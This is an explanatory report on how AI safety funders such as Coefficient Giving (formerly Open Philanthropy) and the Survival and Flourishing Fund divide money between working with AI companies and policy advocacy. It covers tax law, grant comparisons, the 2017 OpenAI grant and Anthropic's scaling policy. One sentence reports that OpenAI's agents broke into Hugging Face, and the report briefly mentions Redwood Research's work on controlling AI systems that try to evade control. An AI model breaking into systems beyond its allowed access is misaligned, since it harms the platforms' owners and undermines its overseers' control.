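# How Open Philanthropy and other funders weigh engagement with AI companies against policy advocacy

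## Who funds AI safety and what the money can do

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Governments and the firms that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pay for some of this work, and a few philanthropic funders pay for most of the rest. These funders can try to change what AI companies do by working with them (company engagement) or try to change what governments require of the companies (policy advocacy). Most funders do some of both, and the debate is over how much of each to do.

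### The funders

The largest funder of AI safety is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff and works through Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation that investigates and recommends grants. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, which began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and said the new name reflected its growing work for other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

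Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), though that sum covers malaria, farm animals and housing as well as AI. Technical AI safety, meaning research on the models themselves, received $157 million, up from $46 million the year before.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Panels of evaluators recommend grants and Tallinn pays for them. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommendations, and an outside tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, put AI's share at 86%. For 2026, SFF expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million. Tallinn also gives outside SFF's rounds, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) put his total grants for 2024 at $51 million.

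Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on grants, and the donors make the final decision. It also runs a public pooled fund for risks from AI and other emerging technologies, to which 2,171 donors contributed $1.5 million in 2025. That figure excludes what its private clients give on its advice. Coefficient Giving paid some of Longview's early running costs, so the two funders are not fully separate.

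### What a grant can buy

The most direct way for a funder to engage with an AI company is to give it money, perhaps in return for a board seat. Open Philanthropy did this in 2017 with its grant to OpenAI. Companies that now raise billions from investors have little use for such grants, so this option is mostly gone.

A funder can instead pay outside evaluators to test or review a company's models, or pay researchers whose methods the companies may adopt. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems even if they try to evade control, does both kinds of work. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

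Policy research is further from the companies and means developing and testing proposals for government rules without campaigning for them. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, works mainly in this area, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $756,000 for it in 2025. Policy advocacy means trying to get rules adopted, by lobbying, briefing officials, campaigning or working on elections. In the same round, the fund recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI legislation. Public pressure is furthest from the companies and consists of protests, ratings and campaigns that try to shame or push a company into changing its conduct. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on their safety practices.

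In practice the categories overlap. Nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations are for general support, so the grantee decides how much goes to research and how much to persuasion. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has a sister lobbying organisation, the Action Fund. An evaluator's report on a dangerous model may lead the company to fix it, and may later be cited in a legislative hearing. Training programmes are even harder to classify. MATS, which prepares people for careers in AI safety, reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in the field. Coefficient Giving says they make up a sizeable share of the people doing safety work at several of the largest AI companies and government bodies, so a grant to MATS may advance safety through both companies and government.

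The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, does not divide its work into company engagement and policy advocacy either. Tuna told Stanford PACS that its AI safety funding aims to make the abilities of the most advanced systems more visible, develop safeguards against the worst risks, and train people. The work on safeguards includes both technical research and think tanks working on policy.

### What US law allows

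American tax law treats these uses of money very differently. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains that the restrictions tighten as the tax benefits grow. The legal forms are named after sections of the tax code.

| Legal form | Lobbying on legislation | Supporting or opposing candidates | Can donors deduct gifts from income tax? |
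|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, a 501(c)(3) with one or a few donors | A tax that amounts to a ban | Forbidden | Yes |
| Public charity, also a 501(c)(3) | Limited | Forbidden | Yes |
| Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | No comparable limit | Allowed if it is not the main activity | Generally no |
| Political organisation, section 527 | Generally outside its purpose | Its purpose | No |

A public charity can choose between two ways of measuring its lobbying. The older one depends on whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of its activities, judged on the facts of each case. The other sets a dollar limit. According to *Measuring lobbying activity*, a guidance page from the IRS, the US tax agency, a charity may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that, and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1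 million a year. A charity that spends $10 million a year may therefore spend $650,000 on lobbying, and one that spends $100 million may spend $1 million, or 1% of its budget. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it exceeds the limit by enough over a four-year period.

Political Law Briefing (2026) notes that a charity may spend only a quarter of the allowance on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. For the $10 million charity, the limit is $162,500, which would not fund much of a national campaign.

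Private foundations face stricter limits. They pay a tax on any lobbying, and the tax is so heavy that it "generally acts as a lobbying prohibition", according to the IRS's *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations*. The tax does not apply to nonpartisan analysis, study and research. Nor does it apply to discussion of broad social problems, even with legislators, provided the discussion does not address the merits of a specific bill, according to the IRS's *Taxable expenditures*. This is roughly where the law separates policy research from policy advocacy. A foundation can pay for a report on why governments might want outside tests of AI models, but it cannot pay someone to tell a senator to vote for the bill that requires them. It may give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying, as long as it does not earmark the money for that. The rules concern legislation,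 so they mostly don't cover pressing an agency on how to write a technical standard.

Charities and foundations may not support or oppose political candidates at all. A donor who wants to help elect legislators who favour AI regulation must give to a 501(c)(4) group or a political organisation instead, and cannot deduct the donation from tax. Political organisations must disclose their contributors, while 501(c)(4) groups offer more anonymity. Large funders often keep a separate organisation for such donations. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists an Open Philanthropy Action Fund among the organisations that became independent in 2017.

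None of these limits applies to company engagement. A foundation can spend as much as it likes on evaluators, or on research it hopes OpenAI will adopt. Money that a donor has already placed in a private foundation cannot fund lobbying, so some of the tilt in AI safety funding towards research and evaluation may reflect the tax code as much as anyone's view of what works.

### Comparing one grant with another

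Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, describes the organisation's traditional method as equalising marginal returns, meaning the good done by the last dollar spent in each area. Funders tend to make their best grants first, so each further dollar in an area usually does a little less good than the one before. If the last dollar spent on policy does more good than the last dollar spent on evaluators, money should move from evaluators to policy until the two returns are equal. The average grant in each area doesn't affect this decision, so policy could have produced the greatest successes of the past decade and still be the wrong place for the next $10 million, if the good opportunities there already have funding.

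In the same 2026 letter, Berger wrote that he wants less focus on the marginal dollar. Many of the organisation's best grants were far above its bar, and they existed only because staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the grantee themselves. A funder who only compares existing proposals misses those opportunities. But Berger also sees the old method as "relatively strategy-agnostic", meaning that a grant that clears the bar gets funded whether or not it fits the funder's theory of how AI will go well. He says Coefficient Giving has no single theory of that kind.

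Nobody can observe the returns on AI safety grants. In its work on lead poisoning, Coefficient Giving can measure lead in people's blood. For catastrophic risks, it concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants is "less illuminating", and it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against each other. Laws passed and company policies adopted are only intermediate goals, and a grant's effect even on those is hard to detect. If a grant raised the chance of a certain kind of bill passing from 20% to 21%, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 25,000 bills with the grant and another 25,000 without it. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the chance that a company adopts a practice would take about 300 companies with the grant and 300 without, but only a handful of companies build the most capable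 models.

So funders estimate. An invented example shows how much depends on the estimates. A funder has $10 million and two proposals:

- A policy advocacy grant would raise the chance of a binding safety law by 1 percentage point.
- A company engagement grant would raise the chance that three leading AI companies all adopt a safety practice voluntarily by 10 percentage points.

Suppose the voluntary practice is worth 1 unit of good if all three adopt it. The company grant is then worth 0.10 units in expectation. The advocacy grant is worth 0.01 times the value of the law, so it is better only if the law is worth more than ten times as much as the voluntary practice.

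A law could be worth that much because it would bind companies that refuse to volunteer, including ones that do not exist yet, and a company cannot drop it when a competitor pulls ahead. If the three companies account for 60% of the risk and keep up the practice for two years, while the law covers 90% of the risk and lasts eight, the law is worth six times as much, assuming the protection is otherwise equal. The company grant then comes out ahead, 0.10 to 0.06. If the law lasts fifteen years, it is worth a little over eleven times as much, and the advocacy grant comes out ahead. A law that legislators weaken, or that regulators never enforce, could be worth less than the voluntary practice.

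A grant's value also depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. An AI company can pay for its own evaluators, but it has less reason to pay for a law that binds it. The table shows how much more valuable the law must be than the voluntary practice under different guesses about who else would have paid.

| Chance that someone else would have paid in full | Advocacy grant: units of good | Company grant: units of good | Advocacy wins if the law is worth more than |
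|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 0.010 × value of the law | 0.10 | 10 times the practice |
| 20% for advocacy, 80% for company work | 0.008 × value of the law | 0.02 | 2.5 times |
| 80% for advocacy, 20% for company work | 0.002 × value of the law | 0.08 | 40 times |

When the law is valued at six times the practice, the second row reverses the earlier ranking, with advocacy at 0.048 and company work at 0.02. But this comparison leaves out what the other payer does with the money it saves. A philanthropist would still have $10 million to give. If that money goes to something half as good as the grant it would have funded, adding its value brings advocacy to 0.054 and company work to 0.06, which puts the company grant slightly ahead again. If the other payer is the AI company itself, the money it saves probably goes back into the business, and there is nothing to add.

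Legal limits also affect this calculation. If the $10 million is for lobbying, a single charity that uses the dollar limits would need at least ten years to spend it. A 501(c)(4) group could spend it in one legislative session, but the donor could not deduct the gift. For a donor who would save 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity, losing the deduction makes the advocacy grant cost about one and a half times as much and raises the break-even in the first row from 10 to about 15.

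Funders have some evidence about what others would pay for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond what Tallinn was willing to fund, so other donors can see what the fund's evaluators thought was worthwhile and still short of money. The fund also makes part of its support conditional on outside gifts. Of the $548,000 it recommended in 2025 for METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, $428,000 was a pledge to match other donations.

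But this evidence goes out of date quickly. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan reported that this projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, which Anthropic has since done. If even a small part of that money reaches AI safety, several funders will be willing to make many of the grants that only one would make today. Funding could also shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash would reduce their wealth as well as the new money.

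## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and Holden Karnofsky's case for working with AI companies

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, could spend the money as it chose. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky has argued for working with AI companies ever since, and in 2025 he went to work for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

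### What Open Philanthropy expected

Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected the grant's main benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI rather than the money. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to push for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal.

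Open Philanthropy's reasoning started from transformative AI, its term for AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Few organisations outside universities and government were trying to build it, and Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two leaders. It expected that safety researchers would need jobs at such organisations, which would also help shape policy if transformative AI came close.

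Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers and explained why it was giving so much. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. Planning ten years ahead was very hard, so a relationship that could be useful in many situations looked better than a bet on one line of research. OpenAI also had other donors, so Open Philanthropy would not be providing too much of its budget.

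Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, and it did not say whether those included Amodei's and Christiano's views.

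Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally every year and more thoroughly at the end of the three-year grant. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how far the two organizations' leaders agreed about the risks of AI. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI was doing a significant amount to reduce those risks, or was tangibly moving that way because of Open Philanthropy's involvement.

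### What came of the board seat

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei, which gave Karnofsky a conflict of interest. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee then at a Georgetown University think tank, succeeded him. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and Toner lost her seat soon after.

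Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extremely important. It had less reason to be confident about what a board seat could achieve. The directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive, but when they used it, pressure from employees and investors led to the decision being reversed. This happened more than three years after the grant ended, so it is weak evidence of what Karnofsky achieved during his four years as a director.

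Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any of the reviews it planned. It also does not appear to have given OpenAI more money, but that is weak evidence of disappointment, because OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and could then raise far more from investors. One defender of the grant, who went back over the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky about it, argues that it is hard to show what any single director changed. The defender says Karnofsky made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. That may well be true, but influence was the main thing Open Philanthropy expected for its $30 million, and outsiders cannot tell how much it got without a review.

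### Whether the grant helped OpenAI too much

Critics objected within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, noted that $30 million was about 3% of the billion dollars OpenAI expected to have. He reasoned that OpenAI hardly needed the money, so it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that a year later a donor would see OpenAI among the safety grantees, notice that the others had not spoken out about its problems, and conclude that the whole field endorsed it.

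Some of Hoffman's readers doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another reader noted that OpenAI had not necessarily received the money pledged to it, so $30 million could be a much larger share of what it could spend. That reader was right, as OpenAI later put the total donations to its nonprofit at about $130 million, which would make Open Philanthropy's share close to a quarter.

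This weakens Hoffman's first objection and strengthens his second, which was that if the grant did make OpenAI substantially bigger, it scaled up an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous. The defender who consulted Karnofsky argues that OpenAI would have existed anyway, and that without the grant it would probably have run short of money earlier and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or its founding donors would have given more. A critic answered that cutting-edge AI research depends partly on luck, so each extra million pays for more experiments and raises the chance of a result that impresses investors. Both accounts are plausible, and they probably differ by months of progress, which nobody can now measure.

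Karnofsky gave his own answer in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He added that the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, since much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. This defence again depends on the board seat, for which there is the least public evidence.

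### What Karnofsky asks of AI companies

By February 2023, Karnofsky wanted more from AI companies than a grant could buy. *What AI companies can do today to help* (Karnofsky, 2023) lists what he wanted and is addressed to the companies and their staff. He disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and held shares in both.

Karnofsky wants companies to put some of their best researchers on alignment, give safety teams real power and work with outside researchers. He also wants much stronger security than commercial interests would justify, which could take years to build. He argues for security on the assumption that some developers are careful and others are not. Careful developers with the better AI can take time to make it safe, but they lose that time if a careless competitor steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

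Karnofsky also argues that companies should help develop safety standards and follow them before any law requires it. A standard would describe a dangerous ability and the precautions a company must take once it observes that ability in a model. He expects that a public promise to follow a standard would make it harder for people inside a company to release something unsafe. Newer companies would feel some pressure to make the same promise, because refusing could put off employees and investors. Governments could later write similar rules into regulations and treaties.

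Karnofsky also asked AI companies to avoid hype by putting out fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers. He thought the world was not ready for transformative AI and that excitement would draw in money and careless competitors. In response to the objection that hype at least warns the public, he argued that people easily grasp that AI is powerful and conclude that their own side should build it, but miss the less obvious risks.

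Karnofsky also thinks companies should prepare for decisions that would cost them money. Shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable but dangerous model, so he favours legal forms that allow a company to put the public first, such as a public benefit corporation or control by a nonprofit. His example of nonprofit control was OpenAI. Nine months later, its directors dismissed the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. Karnofsky also wants companies to work out in advance when they would stop training more powerful models and whom they would tell, and to warn employees and investors that a halt is possible. Companies could make commitments about all this, but he thinks these should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the circumstances well enough.

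Finally, companies have to succeed. A careful company that cannot raise money, recruit or build leading models will have little effect on anyone else. Karnofsky admits that this goal is in tension with the rest of the list, especially the request to avoid hype, and compares balancing them to walking a tightrope.

He was less keen on some measures that companies present as public-spirited. He thought filters against pornography and misleading images may be worthwhile, but not a key way to reduce the largest risks. He thought releasing models openly could feed hype and make safety standards harder to enforce, and called it mostly negative, or at best neutral, for the risks that worried him most. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he said only that he doubted open release was highly beneficial.

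Karnofsky's remark about governments matters most for the choice between company engagement and policy advocacy. He wrote that AI companies generally should not try to draw more government attention to AI, though forming relationships with policymakers could be good. He did not address whether a charity should brief officials or a funder should pay for the briefings. Nor was he opposing regulation, since he hoped in the same essay for regulations and enforceable treaties.

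A reader, Sam Ward, objected that governments are better suited than companies to handle such a danger because they have at least some incentive to consider the public good. Ward wrote that corporations have a long record of ignoring the harm they do to others, from the East India Company in Bengal to modern tobacco and oil firms. Karnofsky replied that there was truth in this, but that involving governments too early could also do a lot of damage. Another critic wanted the companies to shut down their AI research. Karnofsky answered that he would consider any reliable way to slow AI worldwide, but that stopping only the more cautious companies would be worse than stopping none.

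### How company standards might become law

Soon after the essay appeared, Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy to work on safety standards. With Christiano and METR, the outside evaluator, he developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company says in advance what protections it will need if its models reach a certain level of ability. If a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to make its safeguards hard to get around. In 2024 he moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, where he called these "if-then commitments". He moved partly to end any ambiguity about his role in Open Philanthropy's funding decisions, given his marriage. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on its scaling policy.

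Karnofsky expects such standards to help regulation by showing which protections work and what they cost. In his experience, officials care a great deal about whether a safety rule would hold back the industry, so they are much more willing to require what companies already do. Once a few companies have tried a practice and others have copied it, a law can bind the ones that refuse. He says much of the most promising regulation that has passed or nearly passed calls for something like a scaling policy. But he concedes that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections, or a pause when protections fall short. If he is right about officials, what companies will do voluntarily limits what the law will require of them, at least in the current political climate.

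In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, from July 2025, the careers charity 80,000 Hours asked Karnofsky why anyone should concentrate on companies instead of government policy. He agreed that government policy is essential for getting the risk really low, then gave an example from farm animal welfare. When Open Philanthropy entered that field, many activists were trying to turn people vegan and probably hoped for an eventual ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy paid advocates to press grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs, and the pledges came quickly. Karnofsky put compliance at about 50%, or perhaps more, and considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. He said a law would have done more, but a company may give in to as few as ten protesters, whereas advocates have to fight for every line of a law.

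The comparison supports putting pressure on companies more than it supports joining them. The egg campaigners were outsiders who relied mainly on bad publicity, which makes them closer to the protesters and ratings websites that other AI funders support than to a director on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky links the two by arguing that someone has to find measures cheap enough for companies to accept, as the cage-free standard was, and he thinks AI companies are good places to find them. He accepts that this approach makes things better without making them safe. Some measures that AI safety may need, such as delaying a profitable model, would be expensive.

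Karnofsky's case for Anthropic is that it can develop inexpensive protections for others to copy, attract talent by being responsible and so push competitors to be responsible too, and tell the world what its models can do. He thinks it can do these things only while its models are among the best. He also rejects the view that AI companies are trapped in a race they would all like to leave. He told 80,000 Hours that several competitors would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that this was less true in 2019, when there were only a few serious companies and their leaders worried more about the dangers. Karnofsky partly agreed, but doubted that people would have made much use of the extra time. His concession makes the 2017 grant harder to defend than his present job, since slowing OpenAI would have affected a larger share of the field then.

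He also thought there was slightly too much investment in policy work, especially at the US federal level, because the political climate was unfavourable. He still called this work good, and his criticism was only about where the next dollar or person should go. His wife is Anthropic's president, and he acknowledged that nobody would regard him as neutral wherever he worked.

### The 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy

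Karnofsky's preference for measures that put little burden on companies over strict promises became company policy in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped what many people had read as a promise to stop developing more powerful models if Anthropic could not make them safe. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main argument is that less responsible companies could take the lead if it slowed down while others did not.

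Karnofsky led the rewriting and defended it the same day. He thinks the old policy did some good. It forced many departments to work together on protecting Anthropic's models against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts the company would have managed this otherwise. But the next set of requirements seemed to call for security against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might become capable enough to trigger those requirements within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in that time without something like a pause. Staff therefore felt great pressure to conclude that a model had not reached the threshold. He does not think they judged unreasonably, but he did not want the company's risk assessments to depend on their resisting that pressure.

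He also doubts that one company pausing alone would persuade anyone. There may be a long period when a company can neither show that its model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. If the company paused then, he expects that competitors would carry on and officials would think it alarmist. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it plans to do alone. Anthropic sets itself ambitious but achievable goals and publishes regular reports on the risks. Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He hopes that as companies adopt more measures that do not slow them down, the law can require more.

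Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saw the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed revisions, and that METR's original proposal included an escape clause for companies whose competitors raced ahead. He admitted that it was easy to get a different impression and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Another critic reported that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him to treat the policy as a firm commitment.

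Karnofsky has been fairly consistent, and wrote in 2023 that such commitments should generally be non-binding. But the record is discouraging for anyone who hoped a voluntary promise could replace a law. The first version of Anthropic's policy dated from September 2023, so the apparent promise to stop lasted less than two and a half years, and Anthropic dropped it before it had forced a pause. Anthropic kept the protections against weapons misuse, which were feasible to maintain. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026.

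### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for and against joining

Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith both moved from senior positions at Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research on how AI might develop and how dangerous it could be, left at the end of October 2025 to help decide what character and values Anthropic's model, Claude, should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) discussed the arguments against his decision and conceded more to the critics than Karnofsky usually does.

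One objection is that Anthropic does more harm than good by intensifying the race and bringing dangerous AI closer. Carlsmith thinks it probably does more good, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a person can do good work inside a harmful organisation, so he would not treat that harm as decisive. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But CA23 believes Anthropic plans to get ahead and then use its lead for safety research, and expects that lead to be less than a month.

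Others argue that restraining AI development should be the priority, and that people can best work on this from outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist it. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important. He answers that a pause is mostly useful for buying time to make AI safe, so someone also has to do the safety research, and that companies can support restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger and backing regulation. Companies can do these things, but they would still have incentives to resist restraint.

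Carlsmith has no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and says he is mostly "biting the bullet". He negotiated terms on his freedom to speak before he joined. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, as long as he speaks only for himself. He accepts that colleagues, salary and shares could still distort his views, and he intends to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave.

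His last worry was that people would take his move as an endorsement, much as Hoffman had feared with the OpenAI grant. To prevent this, he wrote that the technology Anthropic is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thinks Anthropic may reach a point where it should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

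## Open Philanthropy's policy grants and the advocates who want more

While Karnofsky concentrated on companies, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance. He uses the term for the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, including the companies' own policies. Most of his early grants paid for research and training.

### Why research and training came first

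Muehlhauser explained this choice in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). To show what such grants can achieve, he gave an example from nuclear weapons policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger from its arsenal. Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report, Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter helped draft the law that followed. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads. Advocates could also cite this example, since the report changed nothing until Carter and his colleagues met the senators and he helped draft the law.

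Muehlhauser's main reason for caution was "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing almost nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, or one per $25,000. If the grant also had a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, leaving a 30% chance of doing almost nothing, the expected benefit would fall to 10 units, or one per $100,000.

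He therefore favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, scholarships and career advice for people who might work on them, and training for officials. He would also fund advocacy for goals that Open Philanthropy thought were good, but in 2020 it had no settled list of them.

That order made sense for a new field, but Open Philanthropy had been less cautious with companies. People still disagree about whether its 2017 grant to OpenAI did good or harm.

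### Think tanks, fellowships and one lobbying group

Open Philanthropy's largest early policy grants went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They totaled $97 million, according to Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. That is more than three times what OpenAI received, so the OpenAI grant is a poor guide to where Open Philanthropy put most of its money. Open Philanthropy also gave the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) $2,537,600 over two years for research and for training people to enter the field.

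| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 | Research and advice on technology and security |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million in 2022 | Salaries of its first fellows |
| RAND, a large think tank | $5.5 million in April 2023 | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million in May 2023 | Research on biosecurity |
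| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $3 million in August 2024 | General support |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million over two years, from 2025 | Policy research |

Horizon places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries. Their work can include drafting bills. Horizon says it does not pursue particular policies or choose which congressional offices the people it places will join.

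Americans for Responsible Innovation is the only group in the table organised as a 501(c)(4), which can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Two people separately searched Open Philanthropy's published grants and found no other grants to AI safety groups of this kind. Muehlhauser has said that his colleagues spend almost no time advocating specific policies themselves. They fund many organisations that develop, debate and advocate policies, and these organisations often disagree.

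### How applicants were judged

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026, invited work in six areas:

- technical governance, such as model tests and security standards
- government policy
- the policies of AI companies
- international agreements
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategy, including how dangerous AI might arise

The same programme covered government and company policy. Coefficient Giving wanted proposals for practices that companies "could volunteer or be required to implement", such as outside audits and incident reports. A good audit design could be useful to a company and later to a legislator.

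Coefficient Giving's staff looked at six things: whether the project had a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk, the applicant's track record, strategic judgment, awareness of what could go wrong, cost-effectiveness, and scale. The initial one-hour application focused on the first three. A first grant was usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Coefficient Giving thought other funders should ideally support anything smaller, though it would consider small projects they had rejected. It preferred researchers at think tanks or universities to independent ones, set a higher bar for general support than for specific projects, and discouraged new organisations with broad aims.

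These rules favour the early stages of advocacy. A think tank could get money to write a detailed proposal, or a training programme to teach officials about AI. The call's examples of fundable work even included a website tracking companies' safety promises, which might put some public pressure on them. The call did not mention lobbying, protests or election campaigns. It did not ban advocacy, but a new protest group asking for $100,000 would have been too small and would have lacked a track record and the backing of a research institution.

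Coefficient Giving closed the call because it wanted staff to spend more time looking for important gaps and filling them. It expected its total spending on AI governance to keep growing.

### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

Technical safety grants jumped in 2025, when Coefficient Giving made more than 200 of them after a large call for research proposals. It had concluded that better AI models made safety experiments more practical, and that money and talent were now the main limits.

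The technical total can be roughly compared with the 2025 policy grants that outsiders have identified in the public database. The table counts the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's two-year grant in full, and counts any grant known only to exceed $1 million as $1 million.

| Category | Grants included | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Everything in the technical team's own total | $157 million | 91% |
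| Policy research | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, GovAI, Center for a New American Security, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative | At least $14.5 million | 8% |
| Policy advocacy | Global Shield, for advocacy on global catastrophic risks | At least $1 million | Under 1% |

This classification is based on each recipient's main work, except for Global Shield, where it is based on the grant's purpose. It leaves out a training fellowship and a journalism centre, which fit neither policy category, and a RAND grant of unknown size. The database is also incomplete. It listed 158 AI grants for 2025, fewer than the technical team alone had made. The policy figures are therefore too low, perhaps by a lot. But even if the true policy total were four times as large, technical work would still have received about 72%.

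Berger says Coefficient Giving is funding a range of approaches because it has no single theory of how AI will go well. The money may not be spread evenly among them. If grantmakers fund whatever meets their standard, more money goes to fields with many applicants ready to use it, and technical safety had hundreds of such applicants in 2025.

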